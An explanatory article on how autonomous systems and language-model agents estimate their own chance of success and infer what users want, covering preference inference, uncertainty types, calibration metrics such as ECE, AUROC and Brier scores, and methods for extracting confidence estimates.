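# How autonomous systems model their own reliability and infer human preferences

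## The two estimates an autonomous system needs

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses its own actions to carry out a task. The term covers robots, planning software and agents built on language models. When such a system acts for someone, that person's satisfaction depends on whether the system can do what it is attempting and whether the attempt is what the person wanted. The system therefore needs to estimate both. Researchers study the first estimate under names such as confidence estimation and machine self-confidence, and the second as preference inference or reward learning.

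Someone asks a household robot to carry a full cup of coffee across a desk with a laptop on it. If the robot drops the cup or tilts it too far on a turn, that is an error of competence, because the robot was trying to do the right thing and failed. The robot could also carry the cup perfectly level but straight over the keyboard, which would horrify the owner. That is an error about preference, and the instruction alone could not have prevented it, since the owner never mentioned the laptop and plenty of people would not mind. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses nearly the same scene, in which a simulated seven-jointed arm carries a coffee cup through a workspace that contains a laptop, a person and four objects irrelevant to the task (an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker pen).

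Software fails in the same two ways. A language-model agent that shortens a contract may garble a clause, or it may neatly delete the one clause the client cared about. Better drafting skill would prevent only the first failure. To avoid the second, the agent would need more information about the client.

### Policies, rewards and evidence about people

A policy is the rule by which a system chooses an action in each situation. To say what makes one policy better than another, researchers usually describe the task as a Markov decision process, which has four parts. The states are the situations that can arise: the angles of the arm's joints, the tilt of the cup, the position of the laptop. The actions are what the robot can do next. The transitions give the probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ of arriving in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and they depend only on the present state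 and action, whatever happened earlier. The reward function $R(s, a)$ assigns a number to each step and so represents what someone wants. The value of a policy $\pi$ from a starting state is the total reward it earns on average,

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

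Errors of competence mostly come from the transitions, when the robot's model of its own arm is wrong, or from an imperfect search for a good policy. Errors about preferences come from the reward.

A reward function encodes assumptions about a person's preferences that are easy to underrate. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a driverless truck that delivers doughnuts while a motorcycle gang tries to steal them. The truck receives −100 for each step on the road, −1000 for each step in which the gang has caught it, and +1000 on arrival. The numbers are arbitrary, but any choice commits the truck to a trade-off. With these numbers, discounting aside, ten more steps on the road lower the total reward as much as one step in which the gang has caught the truck. A dispatcher who would rather wait all afternoon than lose a single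 doughnut has a different reward function, which the truck cannot learn from a map of the roads.

For the cup, Merker and colleagues write the reward of a whole movement $\xi$ as a weighted sum, $R_w(\xi) = w^{\top}\phi(\xi)$. The features $\phi$ include distance from the laptop, height above the table, distance from the person and how upright the cup stays. The weights $w$ represent how much each feature matters to the owner, so the system learns the owner's preference by estimating $w$. The weight on distance from the laptop is large for an owner who worries about the laptop and near zero for one who doesn't care.

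The evidence for that estimate comes from people's demonstrations and feedback. A demonstration is a record of a person doing the task, such as the owner guiding the arm across the desk. Feedback is a person's response to something the system did or proposes to do. The owner might push the arm aside as it moves, choose the better of two routes on a screen, or rate an answer.

### How the two estimates combine

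Write $\theta$ for a possible preference, $H$ for the human evidence so far, and $x$ for the situation. The chance that policy $\pi$ does what the person wanted is

$$P(\text{wanted} \mid H, \pi, x) = \sum_{\theta} P(\theta \mid H)\; P(\text{satisfies } \theta \mid \pi, x).$$

The probability that the policy will satisfy the person's preference follows from the law of total probability. It is the sum, over every preference the person might have, of the probability of that preference given the evidence times the chance that the policy would satisfy it. This calculation makes the simplifying assumption that, once the preference is fixed, the human evidence carries no further information about how well the arm will perform. If demonstrations also teach the robot the physical skill, the second factor must also account for them, but the form of the sum stays the same.

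For example, suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.7 to the owner not minding where the cup goes and 0.3 to the owner wanting it kept away from the laptop. The direct route over the laptop delivers the coffee without a spill 95 times in 100, and the longer, more awkward detour does so 90 times in 100. The chance of doing what the owner wanted is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0, or about 0.67, for the direct route. It is 0.90 for the detour, because delivering the coffee that way without a spill satisfies either owner. A robot that reported 0.95 for the direct route would overstate its chance of doing what the owner wanted by nearly 0.3, even if 0.95 were exactly the chance of not spilling.

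The detour also shows why the robot can't just multiply one overall competence figure by the probability that it guessed the preference correctly. A policy can satisfy several preferences at once, in which case the robot doesn't need to know which of them the owner holds. The direct route becomes the better choice only when the probability that the owner is easy-going rises above about 0.95. Whether the robot should ask before acting is a separate decision that depends on how bad an error would be and how much trouble a question would cause.

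Bayes' rule gives the first factor, $P(\theta \mid H)$, which is proportional to $P(H \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)$, the probability that a person with preference $\theta$ would have behaved as this one did, times the prior probability of $\theta$. Suppose the robot watches the owner carry a cup round the laptop once, and that an owner who minds would go round nine times in ten, while one who doesn't would still go round three times in ten, out of habit or because a lamp was in the way. The probability that the owner minds rises from 0.3 to about 0.56, and the direct route's chance of being what the owner wanted falls from 0.67 to about 0.42, although the arm is exactly as steady as before.

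That update depends on the assumed link between preference and behaviour. The usual model assumes that people are Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they choose each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, and so choose better options more often. But Merker and colleagues observe that people cannot attend to everything at once, so a demonstration may be careful about some features and careless about others. In their example, a user teaches the robot to carry a mug and pays little attention to how close it comes to a person. The robot should then stay confident about the laptop but remain uncertain about how much weight to give distance from the person. Standard inference would instead treat the carelessness as evidence of what the user wants.

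A more awkward problem is that the sum covers only preferences the robot can represent. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a person who pushes a robot's arm down because they want cups kept close to the table, but the robot's list of possible preferences doesn't include distance to the table. Because the probabilities on the list must still add up to 1, Bayes' rule divides all the probability among wrong answers, and the robot can end up quite sure of one of them.

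The second factor requires a yes-or-no definition of "satisfies", but a reward function gives a graded number. Israelsen and colleagues address this with competency standards, which are benchmarks an evaluator compares outcomes against. For the doughnut truck, these might include an expected delivery time, an acceptable fraction of damaged doughnuts, or a number of police tickets and complaints. Given a standard $c$, the second factor is the probability that the reward reaches it, $P(R_\theta(\xi) \ge c \mid \pi, x)$. The robot can estimate this from many simulations of the task or from its record on similar tasks.

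This probability depends on both the system and its circumstances. Israelsen and colleagues point out that a truck able to deliver doughnuts can probably deliver bread or medical supplies over the same roads, since the cargo does not change the difficulty. If the truck must also meet a demand that its designers never considered, such as avoiding potholes or saving fuel, the estimate may no longer hold. The same truck can thus be competent for one dispatcher but not another, which is why the identity includes a separate probability of success for each preference.

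### What more data can remove

Both factors will usually fall between 0 and 1, and textbooks divide this uncertainty into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge and would shrink with more data. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance, such as a draught, a slight slip in the gripper, or an owner who feels differently on different days, and more data would not reduce it.

According to *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), aleatoric uncertainty is randomness that counts as irreducible within a chosen modelling framework, so a richer model may make some of it predictable. For example, the slosh of coffee looks like noise to a robot whose states record only the position of its arm, but a robot that also tracks the surface of the liquid could predict much of it. Researchers disagree about how to classify such cases. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model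 agents, describes two schools. One calls uncertainty aleatoric if no predictor within the given class of models could remove it, while the other withholds the label if a better-suited class would help. The choice also affects epistemic uncertainty, because many methods define it as whatever uncertainty is not aleatoric.

A second problem bears directly on robots that learn from people. "More data" usually means more of the same data, which may not reduce uncertainty even when that uncertainty isn't due to chance. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a small example. Suppose someone flips a fair coin and hides the result. Every training example comes from a place where the labels are random and unrelated to the coin. At a second place, the label is the result of the hidden flip. A system predicting a label at the second place has one full bit of uncertainty,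 and none of it is due to chance, because anyone who saw the coin would know the label. A million more examples from the first place would not reduce that uncertainty, but a single example from the second would remove it.

Young concludes that there are three kinds of uncertainty: chance, ignorance that more of the same data would remove, and ignorance that only data from elsewhere would remove. Uncertainty about the laptop is probably of the third kind. If the owner's feelings about laptops don't affect how they carry a cup over a bare desk, a thousand demonstrations on bare desks provide no information about those feelings. One demonstration with the laptop in place, or one question, could nearly settle the matter. The same applies to competence, since a system learns little from practice with empty cups about how a full one behaves on a sharp turn.

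Young shows that when a fraction $\eta$ of the examples comes from the informative place, the number of examples needed grows as $1/\eta$. If one demonstration in a thousand includes a laptop, the robot needs on the order of a thousand demonstrations before it learns much. Young also proves that when familiar data cannot distinguish the possibilities, adding more of it never lowers this uncertainty and can raise it. These theorems about constructed cases show that the textbook definition fails, but they do not establish how often real training sets have such a gap.

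### Where the two problems came from

The estimate of success comes from probability forecasting, the practice, familiar from weather reports, of assigning probabilities to events and comparing them with what happens. The obvious check is calibration, which means that 80% of the cases given an 80% chance of success should succeed. Theorists found early on that a forecaster can pass this check without any real insight into what produces the outcomes. Young cites a 1998 result of Foster's that a forecaster can achieve calibration even against an adversarial sequence of outcomes.

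Roboticists studied this question as "machine self-confidence". By 2016 it was the subject of a paper at a robotics workshop on trust, *Assurances and machine self-confidence for enhanced trust in autonomous systems*, which *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (2022) cites as earlier work. The motive was practical, since people are quite good at judging from a coworker's performance what else that person can do, but Israelsen and colleagues argue that this skill does not carry over to machines, which succeed and fail in unfamiliar ways.

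Methods for inferring preferences have several origins. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) traces one to the engineer Rudolf Kalman, who in 1964 worked backwards from a controller to the objective it optimises, and another to economists who estimated people's preferences from their choices over time. Stuart Russell introduced the problem to artificial intelligence in 1998, when he proposed inferring a reward function from behaviour. This is called inverse reinforcement learning because ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for good behaviour.

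According to Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, he had two reasons. First, the method might produce models of human and animal behaviour, whose rewards are hard to specify by hand. Second, a reward function transfers to new circumstances better than a policy does. If someone moves the laptop to the other side of the desk, a robot that copied the owner's movements may pass right over it, while a robot that learned to value distance from the laptop can plan a new route.

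Andrew Ng and Russell formulated the problem mathematically in 2000. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* defines the task as "extracting a reward function given observed, optimal behavior" and presents three algorithms for it. It also points out that many reward functions fit any given behaviour equally well, a problem that has persisted in the field. Arora and Doshi note that one of these functions assigns zero reward to everything, which makes all behaviour equally good.

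The two lines of work have mostly developed separately. Israelsen and colleagues come close to joining them, because one of the five indicators in their framework for machine self-confidence is for alignment with the user's intent. They provide detailed computations for two of the indicators, expected outcomes and the quality of the planning algorithm. For the other three, including alignment with intent, they only discuss the difficulties and suggest some ideas for future work.

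## How self-assessment is scored

To check a system's confidence, an evaluator needs a record of attempts. For each attempt $i$, the record gives the confidence $c_i$ that the system reported and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the attempt met the agreed standard of success and 0 if it did not. In these terms, calibration means that

$$P(Y = 1 \mid C = c) = c \quad \text{for every } c.$$

No finite record can test this directly, since a system may report exactly 0.83 only once. Evaluators therefore sort the $N$ attempts into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ of similar confidence and average the gaps. The result is the expected calibration error,

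$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where acc is the share of successes in a bin and conf is the mean confidence. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, a study of robot controllers, also give a version that squares the gaps before averaging, so two published "calibration errors" may not be comparable. Overconfidence is simpler. It is the mean confidence minus the success rate, when that difference is positive.

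Good calibration does not imply competence. As *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out, a model that answers every question wrongly and reports 0% confidence each time has a calibration error of zero.

Nor does good calibration imply that a system can tell its successes from its failures. That ability is called discrimination, and the usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a random success received higher confidence than a random failure. With $n_1$ successes and $n_0$ failures, and with ties counting half,

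$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,y_j=0}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[c_i > c_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{1}[c_i = c_j]\Bigr).$$

### Two systems and 100 jobs

Suppose two systems each attempt 100 jobs and succeed at 35. System A reports a 35% chance of success on every job. System B reports 90% on the jobs it succeeds at and 80% on the jobs it fails.

System A's confidence matches its success rate, so its ECE is 0. But it assigns the same confidence to its successes and failures, so its AUROC is 0.5, the level of chance. System B's confidence is 0.1 too low on its successes and 0.8 too high on its failures, so its ECE is 0.35 × 0.1 + 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.555. Its AUROC is 1 because it assigns higher confidence to every success than to any failure.

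The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2$, and it is sensitive to both properties. The last column of the table shows System B with "90%" replaced by 100% and "80%" replaced by 0%.

| Measure | System A | System B | System B, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 0.35 | 0.835 | 0.35 |
| Overconfidence | 0 | 0.485 | 0 |
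| ECE | 0 | 0.555 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.2275 | 0.4195 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The same trick can't help System A. To see why, group the attempts by the confidence reported, so that $n_k$ attempts received confidence $q_k$ and a share $\bar{y}_k$ of them succeeded. *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) splits the Brier score into two parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (q_k - \bar{y}_k)^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k\, \bar{y}_k (1 - \bar{y}_k).$$

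The first part is calibration error and the second is refinement, which *Calibeating* (2022) explains is the lowest Brier score that any relabelling of the reports can reach. System B's score of 0.4195 is all calibration error, so relabelling would reduce it to zero. Relabelling can't lower System A's 0.2275, which is all refinement, because System A uses only one label and 35% is already the best value for it.

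Real recalibration uses past cases with known outcomes. Platt scaling, for example, replaces $c$ with $\sigma(\alpha c + \beta)$, where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1 and the two constants are fitted to the past cases. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used it on a coding agent with the same 35% success rate as the example. Reviewers built on the agent's own model, GPT-5.2-Codex, gave its finished work a 73% chance of success on average. Platt scaling cut their ECE from 0.42 to 0.01, but it could not improve their AUROC of 0.58 because a rising curve preserves the order of the reports. The recalibrated reviewers are much closer to System A than to the rescaled System B.

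### Why the Brier score is proper

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) recounts that Brier, when he proposed his score, mentioned that nobody could "game" it. The proof takes one line. If the true chance of success is $p$ and the system reports $c$, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

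The last term does not depend on the report, and the squared term is zero only when $c = p$. With a 35% chance of success, the expected penalty is 0.2275 for a truthful report and 0.53 for a report of 90%.

The absolute difference $|c - Y|$ is not a proper score. With the same 35% chance of success, truthfully reporting 35% gives an expected penalty of 0.455, while reporting 0% gives only 0.35. A system trained on this rule would learn to report 0% whenever its chance of success was below 50%. The logarithmic score is proper, but Zollo and Zemel note that its penalty for a failure, $-\log(1-c)$, grows without limit as confidence approaches 1. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1.

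Brier scores from different tests are hard to compare. According to *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for predicting where language models succeed, a predictor that always reports the overall success rate $q$ gets a Brier score of $q(1-q)$. That is 0.2275 when 35% of jobs succeed but 0.0475 when 95% do, so the predictor gets a much better (lower) score on the easier test even though it is no better at telling which jobs will succeed.

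### Accepting only the confident cases

An owner who accepts work only above some confidence threshold $\tau$ cares about two quantities. Coverage is the share of jobs accepted, and risk is the share of failures among them:

$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[c_i \ge \tau], \qquad \text{risk}(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[c_i \ge \tau](1-y_i)}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[c_i \ge \tau]}.$$

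Lowering the threshold produces the risk-coverage curve. System B's risk stays at 0 until coverage reaches 35%, then rises to 50% at 70% coverage and 65% when the owner accepts every job. System A gives the owner no basis for choosing between jobs, so the owner can do no better than accept them at random. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of molecule identification, uses random choice as its baseline. At every coverage, the risk of random choice equals the overall error rate, which is 65% for System A.

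The area under the curve summarizes it in one number. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) computes this area by averaging the risk after each additional case. For the 100 jobs, the area is 0.65 for System A and about 0.29 for System B. Rescaling B's confidence scores changes neither the order of its jobs nor its area.

This average heavily weights the top of the list. A failure ranked first raises the risk at every later point and adds about 0.05 to the area, while one ranked last adds 0.0001. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) constructs a case in which the area improves even though both AUROC and accuracy get worse. To fix this, the paper counts accepted failures as a share of all jobs, including the rejected ones.

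### What spoils a measurement

The choice of bins alone can change the ECE. If an evaluator divides the confidence scale into four equal bins, System B's 80% and 90% reports both fall in the top bin. Their errors partly cancel because they are in opposite directions, and System B's ECE drops from 0.555 to 0.485.

Narrow bins have the opposite effect and can overstate calibration error. Suppose a system's reports are exactly right and all lie close to 35%, and 100 of its jobs are sorted into ten bins of ten. Chance alone will move the success rate in a typical bin away from 35%, so the ECE will average about 0.12 even though the system has no calibration error. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the number of bins that minimises this bias grows with the sample size. *V-ECE* (2026) replaces the bins with a trained classifier, but its estimate then depends on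 how good the classifier is.

AUROC can be calculated without bins, but it is still imprecise when the sample is small. On 100 coding tasks, Kaddour and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.62 for estimates made before the attempt, with a 95% interval from 0.50, which is chance, to 0.75, which is quite useful.

**Success rates that change.** A system may be calibrated on jobs of which 35% succeed and then go to work where only 10% do. If successes and failures each look the same as before and only their proportions have changed, Bayes' rule gives the correction. With $q$ as the old success rate and $q'$ as the new one,

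$$\frac{c'}{1-c'} = \frac{c}{1-c} \times \frac{q'/(1-q')}{q/(1-q)}.$$

A report of 60% should then become about 24%. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) shows that even an ideal forecaster needs this correction. The correction doesn't change AUROC because it preserves the order of the reports. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) uses this as a check. If AUROC differs between the old and new settings by more than sampling error, something besides the proportions has changed, and the formula no longer applies.

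**Wrong answer keys.** Let $s$ be the chance that a grader passes a correct answer and $\alpha$ the chance that it passes a wrong one. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the measured success rate as $r = s\theta + \alpha(1-\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the true rate. If the grader errs 5% of the time in each direction, a system that succeeds 95% of the time has a measured success rate of only 90.5%, so its accurate report of 95% looks overconfident.

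The damage can be much larger on hard tests. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) is a widely used set of 2,500 difficult questions. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check them. They kept 668 unchanged, corrected 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. On the text-only questions whose wording or answer they had corrected, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52%, and its calibration error fell from 63 to 28 on a scale of 100. Over the whole exam, the error fell from 45 to 36. These figures are not plain ECE, because the measure squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy and smooths them. The reviewers also consulted answers from frontier models, which may have biased some corrections towards those answers. Even so, faults in the exam caused much of what had looked like confident error.

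Grading errors also affect AUROC. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) explain in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that errors unrelated to the confidence estimates pull AUROC towards 0.5 without favouring any method. But if the grading and the confidence estimate share a bias, the errors can favour some methods over others. For example, a long answer has a low total probability under the model, because each added word multiplies the total by a number below 1. Some automatic graders that count overlapping words also mark long answers down. Santilli and colleagues found that answer length alone, used as a confidence estimate, did well against proper confidence methods with such graders, but came last when a language model did the grading. They recommend language-model graders, but warn that errors may again coincide if the same model grades the answers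 and supplies the confidence.

Selecting questions that models got wrong can make a model look more overconfident than it is. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated on a large pool of questions, and a test keeps only the ones it got wrong. The test will include one in five of the questions the model answered with 80% confidence. The model's accuracy on the test is zero, so its confidence looks absurd, although the model hasn't changed. The effect is weaker for a different model, but it remains to the extent that the two models fail on the same questions. *Humanity's Last Exam* describes its low scores as "partially by design", because the collection process tried to filter out questions that existing models could answer.

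In a related pattern familiar from psychology, people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) gives regression to the mean as the simplest explanation. Because confidence tracks accuracy only loosely, confidence will be less extreme than accuracy on a set of questions with extremely low accuracy. A high calibration error on such a set is therefore weak evidence about a model's calibration on ordinary work.

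### Before, during and after an attempt

For a task with many steps, a confidence estimate means little unless we know when the system made it. Kaddour and colleagues define the estimate as the probability of success given the information available at that time. Before the attempt, their estimator can read the task and the existing code but can't run or change anything. During the attempt, it also has access to the work so far. Afterwards, it has access to the finished code change but not the results of the tests that decide success.

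These estimates inform different decisions: whether to start, whether to carry on, and whether to accept the result. An average over the whole attempt comes too late for the first two, so Zollo and Zemel mostly use the robot's confidence before its first movement, although they also allow for the mean, minimum or maximum over an episode. Kaddour and colleagues take their estimates at 25%, 50% and 75% of an attempt's total steps. This works well for analysing finished attempts, but a live system can't time its estimates this way because an attempt's length isn't known until it ends.

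### How a step counter can imitate foresight

Some agents report their confidence at every step. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) trains agents to do this and labels each step with the eventual outcome of its attempt. A high AUROC across these steps may mean that the agent can tell a good attempt from a bad one, which Hathidara calls foresight. It may also reflect which tasks are easy or how far along each step is. Hathidara separates these possibilities by calculating AUROC over four sets of comparisons.

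| Comparison | What it compares | What can raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Any step of a successful attempt with any step of a failed one | Task difficulty, step position, foresight |
| Between-task | The same steps, each given the mean confidence for its task | Task difficulty |
| Within-task | Steps of successful and failed attempts at the same task | Step position, foresight |
| Depth-matched | Steps with the same number in attempts at the same task | Foresight |

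Step position matters because failed attempts tend to run longer. If every successful attempt takes 10 steps and every failed one takes 40, a counter that lowers its confidence by the same amount at each step has a pooled AUROC of 0.875 without using any information about the work. Steps 11 to 40 all come from failures, and the counter ranks them below every step of a success.

Those lengths are realistic. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, Hathidara's untrained agent succeeded in 20% of its attempts, but the successful attempts contained only 5.7% of its steps, which implies that failures ran about four times as long. Across ALFWorld and two other text environments, a predictor that used only step depth and the length of the agent's output reached AUROCs of 0.787, 0.855 and 0.799.

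Even between attempts at the same task, the failed attempt is still the longer one, so step count still predicts failure. On ALFWorld, the step counter's within-task AUROC was 0.75, higher than the 0.65 of the untrained agent's own confidence. The depth-matched comparison only compares steps at the same depth, so the counter always ties and scores exactly 0.5. Limiting the pooled comparison to the first three steps had nearly the same effect, with the counter at 0.499 and the agent's confidence at 0.689.

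The step counter may still be useful to a controller, because an attempt that has reached its 35th step is probably failing, but the controller can use the count without the agent's self-assessment. Between-task skill is also useful because an owner with many jobs wants to know which ones to hand over. Foresight about a single attempt is the hardest of these abilities to measure, because it takes repeated attempts at the same task with at least one success and one failure. The untrained agent had both on only 20 of the 128 ALFWorld tasks.

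## Ways to get a confidence estimate from a trained model

An evaluator can estimate the chance that a language model's answer is right from several kinds of evidence. These include the probabilities the model gave to the words in the answer, its reply when asked about the answer, the variation among repeated answers or separately trained models, and the model's internal activity.

### Token probabilities

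A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token before choosing one. The simplest estimate multiplies the probabilities of the answer's tokens. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) writes this as

$$c = \prod_{t=1}^{L} P(a_t \mid x, r, a_{<t}),$$

where $x$ is the question, $r$ is any reasoning the model wrote first, and $a_1, \dots, a_L$ are the tokens of the answer. The product costs nothing extra but penalises length. Five tokens at 0.9 each give 0.59, and twenty give 0.12. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) corrects for this with the geometric mean, $\exp\bigl(\frac{1}{L}\sum_t \log P(a_t)\bigr)$, but the mean can hide the one token that matters. Suppose a model is asked when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened and writes a sentence of 20 tokens. If the year has a probability of 0.3 and every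 other token 0.99, the mean is 0.93.

Raw token probabilities also tend to cluster near 1. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) attributes this to training, which rewards a model for predicting the next token, not for judging whether a finished answer is correct. Reasoning before answering adds to the problem, because the model may assign a probability near 1 to an answer that follows from a mistaken step.

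Further training can make the entropy of a model's token probabilities (a measure of how spread out they are) useless as a confidence estimate. Before Hathidara trained an agent to state calibrated confidence, this entropy predicted the agent's success better than its stated confidence did. The training cut the entropy roughly sixfold. Afterward, on simulated shopping tasks, entropy predicted success with an AUROC of 0.43, below chance, while stated confidence reached 0.85.

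### Asking the model about its answer

The alternative that takes the least work is to ask the model for a number. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) shows the model the question and its own answer, asks for a score from 0 to 100, and divides the score by 100. This works with any model that returns text. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that asking works better after the model has attempted the question than before, with the smallest difference on factual recall and larger ones on logic and mathematics.

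A model's stated confidence may depend heavily on how it is asked for. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen2.5 models to express confidence as a number, as one of five verbal labels, and as a choice between answering and passing. The rank correlations between the formats were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25, all below the threshold of 0.60 set in advance. About 87% of the numerical replies were 90 or higher. In the third format, a correct answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two, so answering was the better choice whenever the chance of being right exceeded two thirds. Yet the models passed on 27% of the questions for which they had reported at least 90.

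Larger models may give more consistent confidence estimates when the format changes. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, replaced a ten-point scale with ten phrases and found agreement between the two formats of 0.95 for a GPT model and 0.94 for a Claude model, where 1 is perfect. This is a smaller change than asking a model to bet on its answer, so the two results are compatible.

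Another approach asks whether the answer is true and ignores the word the model writes. The evaluator reads the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next token and computes

$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{p_{T}}{p_{T} + p_{F}}.$$

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) credits this method to Kadavath and colleagues (2022). The method gives a more finely graded score than asking the model to state a number, which is usually round, but it needs access to token probabilities. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) found that using this method instead of average answer probability lowered expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.13 to between 0.06 and 0.08 for the small model Phi-2. For a distilled DeepSeek model, ECE fell only from 0.38 to between 0.32 and 0.34. Because the same network answers and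 checks, a gap in its knowledge can produce both a wrong answer and a high probability that the answer is true.

### Agreement among repeated samples

Models usually choose tokens with some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. If an evaluator draws $M$ samples, the share that match the proposed answer is a confidence estimate. Matching is easy when the answers are just numbers, but harder when answers with the same meaning can be worded differently, such as "1932" and "It opened in 1932".

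Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, handles this by grouping answers before measuring their spread. A second model checks each pair of answers, and two answers join the same group if each implies the other. The evaluator then estimates the probability $p(g)$ of each group and computes

$$H = -\sum_{g} p(g)\,\log p(g).$$

Suppose ten samples all use different wording, but six mean 1932, three mean 1923 and one means 1930. Treated as ten distinct strings, they have an entropy of 2.30, which wrongly suggests that the model has no preferred answer. Grouped by meaning, they have an entropy of 0.90. If all ten meant 1932, it would be 0. The group probabilities can come from token probabilities or from counts alone. The count-based variant, which *SENECA* (2026) calls discrete semantic entropy, can be used even when a service returns only text.

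If a model gives the same wrong year ten times, the entropy of its answers is also 0, so measuring agreement cannot detect an error the model makes consistently. With ten samples, the share that give a particular answer can take only eleven values, which makes the scores coarse.

### Ensembles

An ensemble compares separately trained models. In the standard version, engineers train $M$ networks from different random starting points and average their predictions, $\bar{p} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m$. They can measure disagreement by subtracting the average entropy of the members from the entropy of the average:

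$$D = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m).$$

If two ensemble members give an event probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their average is 0.5, the same as for two members that both give it 0.5. But $D$ is 0.53 bits for the first pair and 0 for the second, whose members agree that the outcome is uncertain. Disagreement between members is a sign of epistemic uncertainty.

Training an ensemble of several large language models is usually too expensive. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lists standard ensembles as expensive and requiring full training. Fine-tuning a small set of extra weights for each member is less expensive, though the paper still rates the expense as high. Members trained on the same data may also share its gaps. In Young's example of the hidden coin, the uninformative data would not force them to disagree about the flip.

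### Classifiers trained on activations

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. An activation classifier, or probe, learns to predict from these numbers whether the model's answer is correct. The evaluator collects answers with known outcomes, records the hidden state $h$ at a chosen layer and token, and fits a formula such as $c = \sigma(w^{\top}h + b)$. Once the probe is fitted, an estimate takes almost no compute and can be made at any point, even before the model has reached an answer. The middle layers usually work best. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* found the strongest results between layers 16 and 24, and results often declined towards the last layers.

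A probe that seems to measure a model's confidence may only be recognising questions that look hard. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict, before the model had written anything, whether its sampled answers would disagree with each other. On factual questions, the probes worked from the earliest layers. But in 9 of 11 combinations of model and factual question set, a classifier that saw only the words of the question did at least as well as the probe at the layer where its signal first appeared.

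Probes are often better calibrated than a model's stated confidence but no better at ranking. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) measured both in a model trained to forecast news events. The AUROC was about 0.76 for each, but the expected calibration error was 0.044 for the probe and 0.093 for the stated probability. Recalibrating the stated probabilities might have closed much of the gap in calibration without access to hidden states.

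### Temperature scaling and Platt scaling

Engineers can apply Platt scaling, the two-constant correction described earlier, to a network's logits, the unbounded scores that it turns into probabilities. For a yes-or-no prediction with logit $z$, the corrected confidence is

$$c' = \sigma(az + b), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the fitted constants. Temperature scaling also works on logits but has a single constant $T$. For a network choosing among $K$ classes with logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, it reports the confidence

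$$c' = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A temperature above 1 pulls confidence down. In the yes-or-no case, $T = 2$ turns 0.99 into 0.91 and 0.95 into 0.81.

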